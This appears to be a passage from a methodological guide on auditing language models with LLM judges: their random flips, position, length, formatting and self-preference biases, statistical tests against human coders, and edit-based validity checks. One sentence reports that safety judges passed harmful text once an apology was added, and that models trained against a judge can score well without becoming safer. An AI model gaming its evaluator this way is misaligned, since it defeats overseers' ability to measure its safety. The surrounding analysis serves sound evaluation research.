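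Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero without changing the model version. Flip rates ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to nearly 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The likely causes are in the machines that run the models, though Ayyagari did not test them separately. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can depend on which other requests a machine is handling. Many models also use only some of their parts for each token, and other requests can affect which ones. When two tokens are almost tied, these differences can change which one the model picks, and one changed token can alter the rest of an explanation.

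Much of this noise averages out over many texts. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a flip rate of 4.9% on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user prompts, but none of the ten models it judged went from beating the baseline model to losing to it. Some newer judges cannot be set to temperature zero, including three of the seven that Lukassen and colleagues used, which accept no temperature setting.

More runs make a majority verdict more stable. In Yagubyan's data, a majority of 11 runs matched the majority of all 50 with 95% probability. But a stable verdict can still be wrong. In the study by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.992 and the strongest position bias of the 21 judges.

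### Changes of wording, order and version

Setting the temperature to zero does not remove a judge's sensitivity to how the instruction is worded. When Yagubyan gave both judges a second prompt with the same meaning, the majority verdict changed in 25% of cases, though the test covered only ten questions. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses small edits, such as a typo or a synonym, to test whether an instrument is stable, and treats a fully reworded prompt as a new instrument.

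The order of two answers affected the verdicts of older LLM judges much more than those of newer ones. Lukassen and colleagues measured how often swapping the answers changed the verdict and subtracted how often repeating the same prompt changed it. The difference was 37 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, the two judges from 2024, and at most 6 for the five judges from 2026.

On harder comparisons, judges can still change their verdicts when the two answers swap places. Yang and colleagues used pairs in which the worse answer was designed to look appealing, and MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts after the swap. Norman and colleagues measured position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of verdicts favouring the first answer. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. This measure can miss unstable verdicts, because a judge would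 score zero if it picked the first answer in half the pairs and the second in the rest, whatever their order. An auditor can avoid position bias by having the judge label one answer per prompt. If she needs comparisons, she can ask for each one in both orders and record a tie when the verdicts conflict.

Replacing the judge with a newer version can shift all its scores. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000 and compared five pairs of older and newer models. The average score changed in every pair. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. An auditor comparing two models should therefore have the same version of the judge score both.

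A test of pairwise accuracy may not detect the shift, because a judge that scores every answer 100 points lower still ranks them in the same order. Sunkavalli recommends regularly rescoring a fixed set of texts. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five changes reliably, but the smallest change, 19 points, required about 100 essays. The provider withdrew Claude Sonnet 4 during the study, so an auditor cannot assume a judge will remain available for a later replication.

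### Length and formatting

Researchers in 2023 often found that LLM judges preferred longer answers. Norman and colleagues analysed about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges and concluded that this bias had become negligible. They correlated the difference in length between two MT-Bench answers with the judge's verdict, and the correlation was below 0.011 for every judge. They contrast this with earlier reports that length explained 20–40% of the variance.

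Soumik measured length bias differently, with 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge should have called every pair a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. All five of Soumik's judges were also in the larger study:

| Judge | Length correlation, Norman and colleagues | Preference for the padded answer, Soumik |
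|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 |

The two measures capture different things, so Norman and colleagues' finding does not show that an auditor can ignore length. Ordinary answers differ in quality as well as length, and a single correlation across thousands of them can miss how a judge treats filler. Norman and colleagues also used only one rubric and switched off the models' built-in reasoning, and they warn against generalising the result.

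The direction of the length bias may also have changed. Lukassen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, while all five LLM judges from 2026 rated a better answer less favorably when it was padded. Longer answers still do well when the extra text may be useful. In Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, answers to clinical questions ranked 1.31 places higher out of eight for each doubling in length. This is only an association, and completeness was one of the criteria.

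Length can also be a problem in the labels used to check a judge. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a collection in which a rule based only on length matches the labels better than the judge does. The judge may still have no length bias, because the labels in this collection depend on length.

Formatting had a larger effect than length in Soumik's tests. On pairs with the same content, four of the five judges strongly preferred the version with headings and bullet points to plain prose, with bias scores from 0.40 to 0.76. Two people who read 30 of the pairs chose the formatted version only 57% of the time. If an audit compares a model that often uses bullet points with one that writes paragraphs, its scores could reflect the judges' preference for formatting.

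### Preference for a judge's own output

A judge that ranks its own answer first may be biased, or the answer may be the best. To separate these, Ansari and colleagues had eight models answer 620 questions from physicians, and each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing who wrote them. For each answer they calculated

self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from its own author

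All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the gap arises because a judge that raises its own answer pushes the others down. If all eight did so equally, each would be raising its own answer by about 1.07 places.

Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above a competitor's 99.4% of the time, but the other judges also ranked Opus highest, so counting wins would have been a misleading measure of self-preference. Naming the author of each answer slightly reduced self-preference, and removing the rubric barely changed it. Judges may therefore be responding to a familiar style or way of reasoning rather than deliberately favouring themselves.

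Other researchers dispute how common self-preference is. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a judge may pick its own wrong answer because the question is hard. It proposes comparing how often a judge picks its own wrong answers with how often it picks wrong answers from a similarly capable model. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), which used criteria for stories, found no significant self-preference after accounting for quality and excluding two judges that barely distinguished between texts.

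The size of the effect evidently depends on the judge and the task. The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a company that made none of the audited models. Using a different model from the same company may not be enough, since Ansari and colleagues found a similar preference of 1.27 places for answers from the judge's own model family.

### Why a panel may add little

The benefit of a majority vote depends on independent errors, but some texts are hard for every judge. Yang and colleagues describe this by giving each text its own probability *q* that a judge labels it correctly. They assume that *q* follows a beta distribution with parameters *ps* and (1 − *p*)*s*, where *p* is a single judge's accuracy and

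*s* = 1/*ρ* − 1

Here *ρ* is the correlation between errors. When it is high, *q* is close to 0 or 1 for most texts, so the judges tend to be all right or all wrong. For three judges with 90% accuracy, the formula gives:

| Correlation between errors | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97.2% |
| 0.3 | 92.7% |
| 0.7 | 90.4% |
| 0.95 | 90.0% |

Yang and colleagues measured high correlations. When they ran one model several times as a panel, *ρ* was between 0.94 and 0.97 for Qwen3 models and between 0.66 and 0.71 for MiniMax models. Their formula predicted panel accuracy to within 0.02.

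Panels of different models also did worse than they would if their members' errors were independent. A possible reason, according to Lukassen and colleagues, is that typed decision models and LLM judges tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts as each other. A mixed panel can still dilute a bias that only one member has, such as a model's preference for its own answers, but not one that all its members share.

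### What KR-20 measures

It is tempting to look for a reliability figure that needs only the judge's own verdicts. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows why such a figure may not describe the judge at all. KR-20, which Kuder and Richardson published in 1937, measures how consistently the items on a test rank the people who take it. In Zhu's study, texts take the place of people and a checklist takes the place of the test:

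KR-20 = *K*/(*K* − 1) × (1 − Σ *pⱼ*(1 − *pⱼ*)/*s*²)

*K* is the number of checklist items, *pⱼ* is the share of texts that satisfy item *j*, and *s*² is the variance of the texts' total scores. The coefficient is high when texts that satisfy one item tend to satisfy the others.

Zhu constructed 210 short answers to 15 science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims. Because Zhu chose which claims to include in each answer, the correct labels were known without human coding. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged each claim as present or absent. Its output was readable for 180 answers, and 4.72% of those verdicts were wrong. Nearly all the errors were false positives, with Claude marking 10.4% of the absent claims as present and only 0.1% of the present claims as absent.

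KR-20 was 0.5223 on Claude's verdicts and 0.5231 on the error-free labels. A judge that never made a mistake would therefore also have scored 0.52, so the value does not measure the judge's reliability. It is modest because Zhu selected the claims for each answer at random, so whether an answer satisfies one item does little to predict whether it satisfies the others.

The near-perfect match was partly luck. When Zhu added errors at Claude's rates but made them independent of one another, KR-20 fell to an average of 0.470. Claude's actual errors clustered within answers and questions, which made the items look more consistent and raised the coefficient again.

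Zhu then simulated sets of texts in which each text had its own probability of satisfying an item, drawn from a range of width *w* centred on 0.5. With *w* = 0, all texts had the same probability and their totals differed only by chance. With *w* = 0.8, the probabilities ran from 0.1 to 0.9. The judge's error rate stayed at 4.72%, but KR-20 rose from 0.01 to 0.68.

A short calculation explains this. If the judge flips each label with probability *e*, the correlation between two items is

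*r* = *w*²(1 − 2*e*)²/3

and KR-20 is approximately *Kr*/(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*), the Spearman–Brown formula again. The spread of the texts and the judge's error rate enter only through the product *w*(1 − 2*e*). A width of 0.6 with 10% errors and a width of 0.8 with 20% errors both give 0.48, and therefore the same expected KR-20. In the simulation they gave 0.451 and 0.457, although one judge made twice as many errors as the other.

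### Varying the instruction

With only one judge and one prompt, an auditor has nothing to compare the judge with. Zhu's data vary across texts and checklist items, so a statistician can divide their variance into a part for texts, a part for items and a remainder, but not a part for the judge, which is the same throughout. If the judge is too lenient on every item in one text, that text looks better. If it accepts one item too readily in every text, that item looks easy. Its other errors go into the remainder. Similarly, an auditor cannot tell from one human coder's labels how much coders differ.

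To learn about the judge itself, an auditor needs either correct labels or variation in how the judge works. Zhu proposes having the same judge score the same 210 texts with three wordings of the instruction while the checklist stays fixed. This would estimate *W*, the variance between wordings. The dependability of a score from one wording, *Φ*, has the same formula as the ICC for absolute agreement, with *W* in place of the variance between coders:

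*Φ* = *T*/(*T* + *W* + *E*)

Running the same wording repeatedly would not estimate *W*. A judge that always gives the same verdict for a given prompt would get a perfect repeatability score of 1, but in Zhu's simulation of such a judge, changing the wording lowered *Φ* to an average of 0.865.

Three wordings are too few for a precise estimate, since most simulated studies gave values between 0.67 and 0.99. *Φ* also depends on how much the texts differ, so the auditor should report *W* itself. Zhu has not yet tried the design on a real judge.

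The same approach can include the choice of model. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats both the model and the prompt as sources of variance. Sunkavalli varied the model but kept the rubric the same for the main analysis, with three runs per essay at temperature 0.7. The variance in total scores divided as follows:

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Essays and their topics | 60.2% |
| Some judges being stricter overall | 16.7% |
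| Judges differing about particular essays or topics | 15.3% |
| Repeated runs of the same judge | 7.8% |

Differences between judges accounted for about four times as much variance as differences between repeated runs. For essays like these, an auditor would learn much more about the uncertainty in her scores by adding a second judge than by running the first one again.

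## Testing a judge against human coders

Several judges can agree and all be wrong, so an auditor has to compare a judge's labels with human coders' labels before relying on the judge.

### Designing the comparison

This comparison needs held-out responses, as does the test of a revised codebook. Suppose the auditor tries ten prompts on the same 100 responses, and each prompt would match her coders 80% of the time in the long run. If the prompts' errors are unrelated, the best of the ten will score about 86% by luck. She should therefore settle the rubric, prompt and model version before she runs the judge on a random held-out sample. Her coders should label that sample without seeing the judge's labels.

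Several coders should label each test response, because a judge's score means little without a human score to compare it with. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) reports that GPT-4o matched the majority label for only 38% of items in a task about how pairs of words are related. That score is less poor than it looks, because the task had 16 categories and two people agreed on only 33% of the items.

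The human score also has to measure the same thing as the judge's score. Suppose three coders and a judge each label 90% of answers correctly, with independent errors. Any two of them will agree on 82% of answers, but the judge will agree with the coders' majority on 88%, because the majority is right more often than any single coder. An auditor who compared 88% with 82% would wrongly conclude that the judge is better than the coders.

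A researcher also needs results for each category and each audited model. If a judge finds 90% of the condescending answers from one model and 60% of those from another, its 75% average hides that it favours the second model. Such a gap is hard to detect in a small sample. If each model contributes 20 condescending answers to the test and the judge finds 18 and 12 of them, the 95% intervals overlap, running from 70% to 97% and from 39% to 78%.

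### Showing that a judge is close enough

It is a common mistake to conclude that a judge can replace a human coder because a test finds no significant difference between how often the judge and a second coder agree with the first. Suppose that on 50 responses the second coder matches the first on 44 and the judge matches the first on 39, with 4 responses where only the judge matches and 9 where only the second coder does. The judge's agreement rate is 10 percentage points lower, with a 95% interval from 24 points lower to 4 points higher, so the difference is not significant, but the judge could still be 24 points worse. With 5,000 responses, a one-point difference could be significant but too small to matter.

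Unlike a standard significance test, an equivalence test starts from the assumption that the judge and the human coders differ by more than is acceptable. The auditor decides in advance how large a difference to tolerate in either direction, and calls the judge equivalent only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within those limits. A small sample makes equivalence harder to show because it widens the interval.

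Liu (2026), in *Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, used this method on 200 passages from debates on public safety in the UK House of Commons. Two trained coders, one of them Liu, scored each passage independently on three dimensions: how well the speaker justified a position, how respectfully the speaker treated social groups, and how far the speaker engaged with counterarguments. Four language models scored each passage five times, and the median of their median scores became the ensemble's score. For each dimension, Liu calculated

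*δ* = AC1(ensemble, lead coder) − AC1(lead coder, second coder)

and required the 95% interval for *δ* to lie within ±0.10, a band registered before the coding. The version of AC1 gives partial credit for near misses.

| Dimension | Two coders | Ensemble and lead coder | *δ* (95% interval) | Ensemble and second coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | 0.78 | 0.74 | −0.04 (−0.070 to −0.005) | 0.87 |
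| Respect for groups | 0.94 | 0.89 | −0.05 (−0.080 to −0.025) | 0.93 |
| Counterarguments | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.00 (−0.064 to 0.058) | 0.76 |

The ensemble passed on all three dimensions. For justification and respect, the interval excludes zero, so the ensemble agreed with the lead coder detectably less than the second coder did, but the difference was within the band Liu had set. With a band of ±0.05, the ensemble would have failed on all three.

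The verdict also depends on which coder is used as the reference. If it were the second coder, the difference for counterarguments would be 0.76 − 0.48 = +0.28, well outside the band. Liu wanted a two-sided band because a judge that agrees with a coder far more than another human does may not be coding faithfully. Liu had expected the ensemble to agree more with the second coder, since the lead coder wrote the codebook and may have known more about its intent than the text conveys. A third coder could have tested that explanation.

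Matching the level of agreement between human coders means little when that agreement is poor. For counterarguments, the lead coder gave the top score to 47.5% of passages and the second coder gave it to 1%. Liu therefore accepts the ensemble as a second coder on this dimension, but not as the only coder.

Liu accepts the judge as the only coder for justification and respect, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the AC1 values. The two coders' weighted kappa was only 0.12 for justification and 0.25 for respect. Liu had registered kappa as the main measure and switched to AC1 because most passages had the same score. If the lead coder gave 90% of passages the middle score for respect, a program that gave every passage that score would reach an AC1 of about 0.95.

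### The alternative annotator test

The alternative annotator test, or alt-test, by Calderon and colleagues compares the judge with each coder in a group. It needs at least three coders and usually 50 to 100 responses.

1. Set one coder aside.
2. For each response, find the share of the remaining coders who chose the judge's label and the share who chose the absent coder's label.
3. Calculate *ρ*(judge), the share of responses on which the judge did at least as well as the absent coder, and *ρ*(coder), the share on which the coder did at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
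4. Test whether *ρ*(judge) > *ρ*(coder) − *ε*, where *ε* is an allowance for the judge's lower cost.
5. Repeat for every coder, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues set *ε* at 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. Suppose the judge does better than the absent coder on 8 of 100 responses, worse on 12 and equally well on 80. Then *ρ*(judge) is 0.88 and *ρ*(coder) is 0.92. The judge wins if *ε* is 0.2 (*t* = −3.6) but not if it is 0.1 (*t* = −1.3).

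They tested six models from 2024 or earlier on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. GPT-4o passed the word task despite its 38%, but with a plain prompt it failed a task comparing chatbot conversations, where it matched 68% of majority labels. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions about the framing of climate articles, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro each won against all four coders.

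Results within a dataset could vary widely. When models judged the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer young people, all of them passed the test for sensitivity, but all failed on four of the ten aspects, which often required emotional intelligence or an understanding of context. A judge's success at finding insults is therefore weak evidence that it can find condescension.

The basic alt-test can pass a useless judge when the property is rare. For example, three coders might each flag 90% of the answers that blame the drinker and 5% of the others, with independent errors. If 5% of answers blame the drinker, a judge that never flags anything would match the other two coders better than the left-out coder does on about 4.3% of answers, worse on 3.7%, and equally well on the rest. That judge would usually pass, even with *ε* at 0.1. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified test for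 unbalanced labels, which an audit of stigma would need.

A newer test avoids this problem by using Krippendorff's alpha. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, repeatedly draw a random sample of responses with three human labels each, replace one of the three with the judge's label, and measure how much alpha changes. The judge passes if

alpha(mixed) − alpha(human) + 0.1 × (1 − alpha(human))

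is above zero in at least 95% of the draws, which means that disagreement may rise by no more than a tenth. In the example above, the judge that never flags anything would lower alpha from about 0.41 to 0.18 and fail. The test also works when different people label different responses, as they often do in crowdsourcing.

Omar and colleagues, unlike Liu, test only whether the judge is worse than the human coders. They argue that a two-sided test would reject a judge that captures what the coders have in common better than a typical coder does. Their argument is convincing for an auditor who wants one label per response. If she also wants the labels to reflect how much people disagree, a judge that makes people look more unanimous than they are is a problem, and Omar and colleagues provide a two-sided version of the test for this case.

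The researchers tested 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With step-by-step prompting, the judges passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset combinations. This rose to 95 when each judge used its best prompt for the dataset, but that figure is optimistic because the prompts were chosen by their test results. The task mattered more than the choice of judge. Every judge passed for sentiment in restaurant reviews, and none passed for hate speech, persuasiveness or loneliness. On the loneliness texts, human alpha was 0.90, but it fell to 0.61 when one label in three was replaced with the best judge's.

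About 100 responses were often enough for the test, though yes-or-no labels need more. Omar and colleagues advise against the test when the human coders' alpha is below 0.2, because in their simulations a judge answering at random began to pass once alpha fell below 0.1. If weighted kappa is comparable to alpha, Liu's coders reached 0.2 only when rating respect. The test also cannot detect errors that the judge shares with the coders.

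### Ranking models and labelling single texts

A judge can rank models correctly and still be wrong about many individual answers. Suppose three models write condescending answers 5%, 10% and 20% of the time, and a judge flags 60% of the condescending answers and 10% of the others. It will flag 12.5%, 15% and 20% of the three models' answers, which ranks the models correctly. But only 24% of the answers it flags from the first model are condescending. The ranking is reliable only if the judge's error rates are similar for every model.

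*How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) studied both levels using interviews with eight mathematics teachers. Five models each wrote one sentence about what the speaker meant in each of 712 excerpts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged all 3,560 sentences using standard measures from Amazon's Bedrock service. Three people rated each of 60 sentences, 12 from each model, for accuracy, nuance and coherence. The intraclass correlation was about 0.5 for a single rater and 0.74 to 0.78 for the average of three.

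| Model | Human average (rank) | Judge average (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4.05 (1) | 4.82 (3) |
| Qwen 3 32B | 3.94 (2) | 4.94 (1) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.78 (3) | 4.92 (2) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.58 (4) | 4.14 (5) |
| Command R+ | 3.48 (5) | 4.54 (4) |

The rank correlation was 0.60, but with only five models it was far from significant (*p* = 0.28). The judge and the human raters ranked the same two models lowest but ordered the top three differently.

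The judge was much less useful on single sentences. It gave 59 of the 60 the highest possible score for coherence, even though coherence had best matched the human ranking of the models. It also penalised reasonable inferences. When an interviewer exclaimed "oh my god, that's a lot", one model wrote that the interviewer was astonished. People rated that sentence 4.89 out of 5, but the judge gave it 2 for faithfulness because the excerpt did not state this outright. A judge that reads so literally would also miss implied condescension in an answer. Another excerpt contained little more than "for math teacher. Yeah, okay", but a model wrote that the speaker was describing extensive experience as an educator. The judge gave that sentence 5, while people gave it 2.22.

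Han and colleagues conclude that judges are better suited to screening out weak models than to replacing human raters. The single-sentence results are good evidence against replacing human raters with this judge, although some of the disagreement may come from the measures, since Amazon's definition of faithfulness does not cover how well a sentence captures implied meaning. The evidence for screening is weaker, because a random ranking would put the same two of five models at the bottom one time in ten, and Gemini's sentences often broke off in the middle, which is easy to spot. The human averages are also based on 12 sentences per model, each about a different excerpt.

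### When more than one label is defensible

All these comparisons assume that a coder's label records what the coder thinks. If a coder finds both "yes" and "no" reasonable but must choose one, the label also records a guess or a habit. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this condition rating indeterminacy. It can arise when a text lacks context or the definition is vague.

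Suppose 20% of coders think only "yes" fits an answer, 50% think only "no" fits, and 30% think either would do. If the coders who accept either label split evenly, 35% of all coders will choose "yes", although 50% consider it a reasonable label. The auditor cannot infer the 50% from the 35%, because she would see the same 35% if that share of coders thought only "yes" fit and the other 65% thought only "no" did.

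A forced-choice test can distort the choice of judge. If a judge and the coders are undecided about the same answers, but the judge picks "yes" when in doubt and the coders pick "no", the test will record a disagreement on every one of those answers. A judge that interprets the text less accurately but also picks "no" when in doubt could score higher.

Guerdan and colleagues propose asking people and judges to mark every label that could reasonably apply, then comparing the sets. The auditor then decides how to treat doubtful cases. She might count an answer as condescending if at least half the coders include "yes", or set a lower threshold if missing a case would be especially harmful. It takes less work to add a "maybe" option and tell coders to use it whenever both labels are reasonable. The "unclear" label in the blame codebook can serve the same purpose if coders and judge follow the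 same instruction about when to use it. In simulations, judges chosen using one rating per item with such an option did as well as judges chosen using three ratings per item without one.

In its published form, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. It reports that judges chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen by comparing sets. In a test on toxic comments, forced choice ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small second to last, but comparing sets ranked Mistral Small first.

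That reversal depends partly on how often people who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". Guerdan and colleagues had to assume this share because the comments came with forced-choice ratings only. In an early version of the paper, they tested several values. Claude remained the best judge for deciding which comments to filter when the assumed share was 20% or less, but Mistral Small overtook it at 30%. The example shows that forced choice can hide the better judge, but not that it did so for these comments.

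### Estimating each group's judgement

Coders who are sure of their labels may also disagree because their groups have different standards, as the clinicians and people in recovery did in the earlier example. Pooling their labels can hide a judge's failure with one group. Omar and colleagues tested judges on a dataset of chatbot conversations rated for safety, with raters in 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four judges passed when the labels were pooled, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters. Human alpha in the pooled data was only 0.20, so these results are less secure than most.

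An auditor can instead estimate each group's average judgement separately. But a random sample of coders will include few people from small groups, and the judge may be least accurate for those groups. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, address this by changing who does the coding as the study proceeds. The judge rates every text, and a small random set of human ratings shows how far its ratings are from those of different groups. A statistical model uses these gaps to predict the judge's error from a coder's age, gender and education. Groups with high predicted error get more than their share of the next batch of coding, and the new ratings update the model. At the end, the human ratings, each weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection, are used to correct the judge's average for each group.

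The test used 1,000 ratings of politeness and 1,000 of offensiveness, with GPT-5.2 as the judge in the main results. Without human correction, the judge's intervals for offensiveness contained an age group's true average only 12% of the time with a plain prompt, and 13% when the prompt told it to answer as a member of the group. With human correction, the intervals contained the true average 95% of the time, whether the human coding was spread at random or directed to the difficult groups.

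Directing the coding helped the group that the judge predicted worst, people aged 50 and over, but made the average across age groups less accurate:

| Average error (percentage points) | Random coding | Directed coding |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness, age 50 and over | 13.6 | 11.2 |
| Politeness, all age groups | 6.4 | 7.1 |
| Offensiveness, age 50 and over | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Offensiveness, all age groups | 3.9 | 6.0 |

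For politeness, the older group gained 2.4 points and the average worsened by 0.7. For offensiveness, the older group gained only 0.4 points and the average worsened by 2.2, which is worthwhile only if the study is mainly about the older group's view. An auditor who mainly wants to know how people in recovery read the answers on alcohol could also set a minimum number of coders from that group before starting.

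## Testing whether a judge responds to the property itself

A judge can agree with human coders because it tracks something that usually accompanies the property. Suppose 85% of the blaming answers in the auditor's test sample contain a harsh word such as "selfish", and only 5% of the other answers do. A judge that detected only harsh words would correctly label 85% of the blaming answers and 95% of the rest, so it would seem accurate. But if an audited model blames people politely, and only 20% of its blaming answers contain a harsh word, the same judge will miss 80% of them.

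### Four assumptions about judges

Chehbouni and colleagues argue that researchers adopted LLM judges before finding out what the judges measure. They question four assumptions: that judges can stand in for people, that they are capable evaluators, that their use can safely grow, and that they are cheap.

Researchers usually support the first assumption with correlations between judges' scores and human ratings, but the scores and ratings may measure different things. In SummEval, a widely used collection of rated summaries, people scored fluency from 1 to 5 while comparing five summaries at a time. Of three later papers that had judges score fluency, one added the irrelevant term "disfluency" to the original definition, one used its own definition, and one gave none. Their scales also differed from the original.

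Chehbouni and colleagues challenge the second assumption by citing evidence that judges confuse criteria such as fluency and relevance. A judge's explanation is weak evidence of how it reached a score, because studies have tested whether these explanations are coherent or stable, but not whether they describe what produced the score.

The third assumption fails if developers use judges both to train models and to test them, because a model can learn to score well with the judge without becoming safer. For example, some safety judges labelled harmful text as harmless after someone added an apology. The objection to calling judges cheap is more about consequences than accuracy, because the price of running a judge leaves out annotators' lost work and the energy the models use.

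The paper argues from selected studies, so it cannot show how often judges fail in these ways, and newer judges have much less of the position bias it describes. Its main point does not depend on that bias, because correlation with human scores is only one kind of validity evidence. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) turns the critique into 45 questions for people who use judges, including what their criteria miss.

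### How much agreement surface form can earn

Chen and colleagues tested how well simple classifiers could reproduce human or benchmark labels without access to the property itself. They trained the classifiers on features such as length, punctuation and short sequences of characters. In four public label sets that contain pairs of responses, the classifiers had to pick the response with the better label, and random guessing would be right 50% of the time. They were right for 55% of pairs in RM-Bench, 62% in both RewardBench and RewardBench 2, and 67% in MT-Bench, where the labels are human votes. A fifth set, HelpSteer2, has no comparable figure because it rates responses individually.

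RewardBench was designed so that length would not reveal the correct response, but the design overcorrected. A rule that always picks the shorter response is right for 59.7% of pairs.

These results show that an agreement figure needs a baseline. Chen and colleagues call the gap between the human ceiling and the best surface classifier "validation power". The results do not show that any judge relies on surface form, because short character sequences also carry some meaning and the MT-Bench voters may really have preferred longer answers.

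An auditor can calculate this for her own labels. Suppose a surface classifier, trained on half of her coded answers, reaches a kappa of 0.55 with the coders on the other half, and the coders reach 0.65 with each other. A judge that reaches 0.58 barely outperforms the classifier, so its score is little evidence that it uses more than surface form. If the classifier had reached only 0.10, the same 0.58 would be good evidence that it does.

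### Editing the text and watching the verdict

A more direct test is to edit a text and see whether the verdict changes. If an edit leaves the property alone, the verdict should stay the same, and if it alters the property, the verdict should change. Chen and colleagues give each requirement its own measure:

*S* = share of property-preserving edits after which the verdict stays the same

*R* = share of property-changing edits after which the verdict changes

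They call *S* invariance and *R* construct sensitivity. *R* differs from ordinary sensitivity, which is the share of responses with the property that the judge labels correctly.

Neither measure is useful alone. A judge that answers "no" to everything never changes its verdict, so it has *S* = 1 and *R* = 0. One that changes its verdict after every edit has *S* = 0 and *R* = 1. Averaging the two measures gives both of these useless judges 0.5, the same as a judge that scores 0.5 on each.

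High values of both *S* and *R* do not show that a judge's labels are correct. With yes-or-no labels, a judge that gets every label backwards has *S* = 1 and *R* = 1, because its verdicts change exactly when they should and otherwise stay the same. The edit test therefore has to accompany a comparison with human labels.

Chen and colleagues tested seven judges across four domains. The property was overclaiming, or making a scientific statement that goes further than its evidence. Some edits broadened the statement, for example by replacing "some" with "all", while others made it more certain, for example by deleting "may". The property-preserving edits changed only formatting, register or clause order.

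One model wrote the edits and a model from another family screened them. Three human annotators judged whether the correct verdict had changed in each of 478 pairs, without knowing which version was the original. The team kept a pair only if the majority agreed with the edit's intended effect, and dropped any type of edit on which the annotators agreed less than 75% of the time. This left 246 property-changing and 96 property-preserving edits.

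The judges graded each statement on a scale, and the researchers chose the cutoff that turned grades into verdicts. A cutoff that makes verdicts change more easily raises *R* and lowers *S*, so the researchers compared all the judges at cutoffs that kept *S* at 0.90 or above. *S* averaged 0.945 and *R* averaged 0.319.

| Edit | Should the verdict change? | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| New formatting | No | 2.9% |
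| More formal register | No | 5.3% |
| Clauses reordered | No | 8.4% |
| Stronger quantifier ("some" to "all") | Yes | 44.5% |
| Claim extended to a neighbouring domain | Yes | 44.5% |
| Stated conditions removed | Yes | 37.9% |
| Single observation restated as a general fact | Yes | 35.8% |
| Wider population | Yes | 29.9% |
| Intensifier added ("substantially") | Yes | 23.5% |
| Hedge removed ("may") | Yes | 21.0% |

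The judges changed their verdicts about six times as often after an edit that changed the property as after a harmless one, so they did react to overclaiming. But they missed two-thirds of the property changes. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest *R*, at 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout had the lowest, at 0.093.

Several features of the study limit what an auditor can conclude from these figures. None of the seven judges was its developer's strongest model. Some judges gave most of their grades at only a few points on the scale, so they may have detected a change without moving the statement across the cutoff, which would lower *R*. *S* may be too favourable because the two types of harmless edit that added length failed the agreement rule, so it doesn't measure the effect of padding. Overclaiming is also unusually easy to edit, since one word can create it. Nobody has yet shown that judges of stigma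 or framing have a similar gap between *S* and *R*.

### A pair of edits for blame

To run the test on the blame code, the auditor needs answers that she can change in one place. The most informative edits separate blame from the words that tend to accompany it:

| Version | Text | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | He started drinking again after two hard weeks at work. His doctor can adjust the treatment. | 0 |
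| Property preserved | He started drinking again after two hard weeks at work. That does not make him weak, and his doctor can adjust the treatment. | 0 |
| Property changed | He chose drink over his children again after two hard weeks at work. His doctor can adjust the treatment. | 1 |

The second version contains the word "weak" but rejects the idea. The third has no insult, but it attributes the relapse to a lack of love, which the codebook counts as blame. A judge that relies on harsh words would fail both halves of the test, because it would change its verdict on the second version but not on the third.

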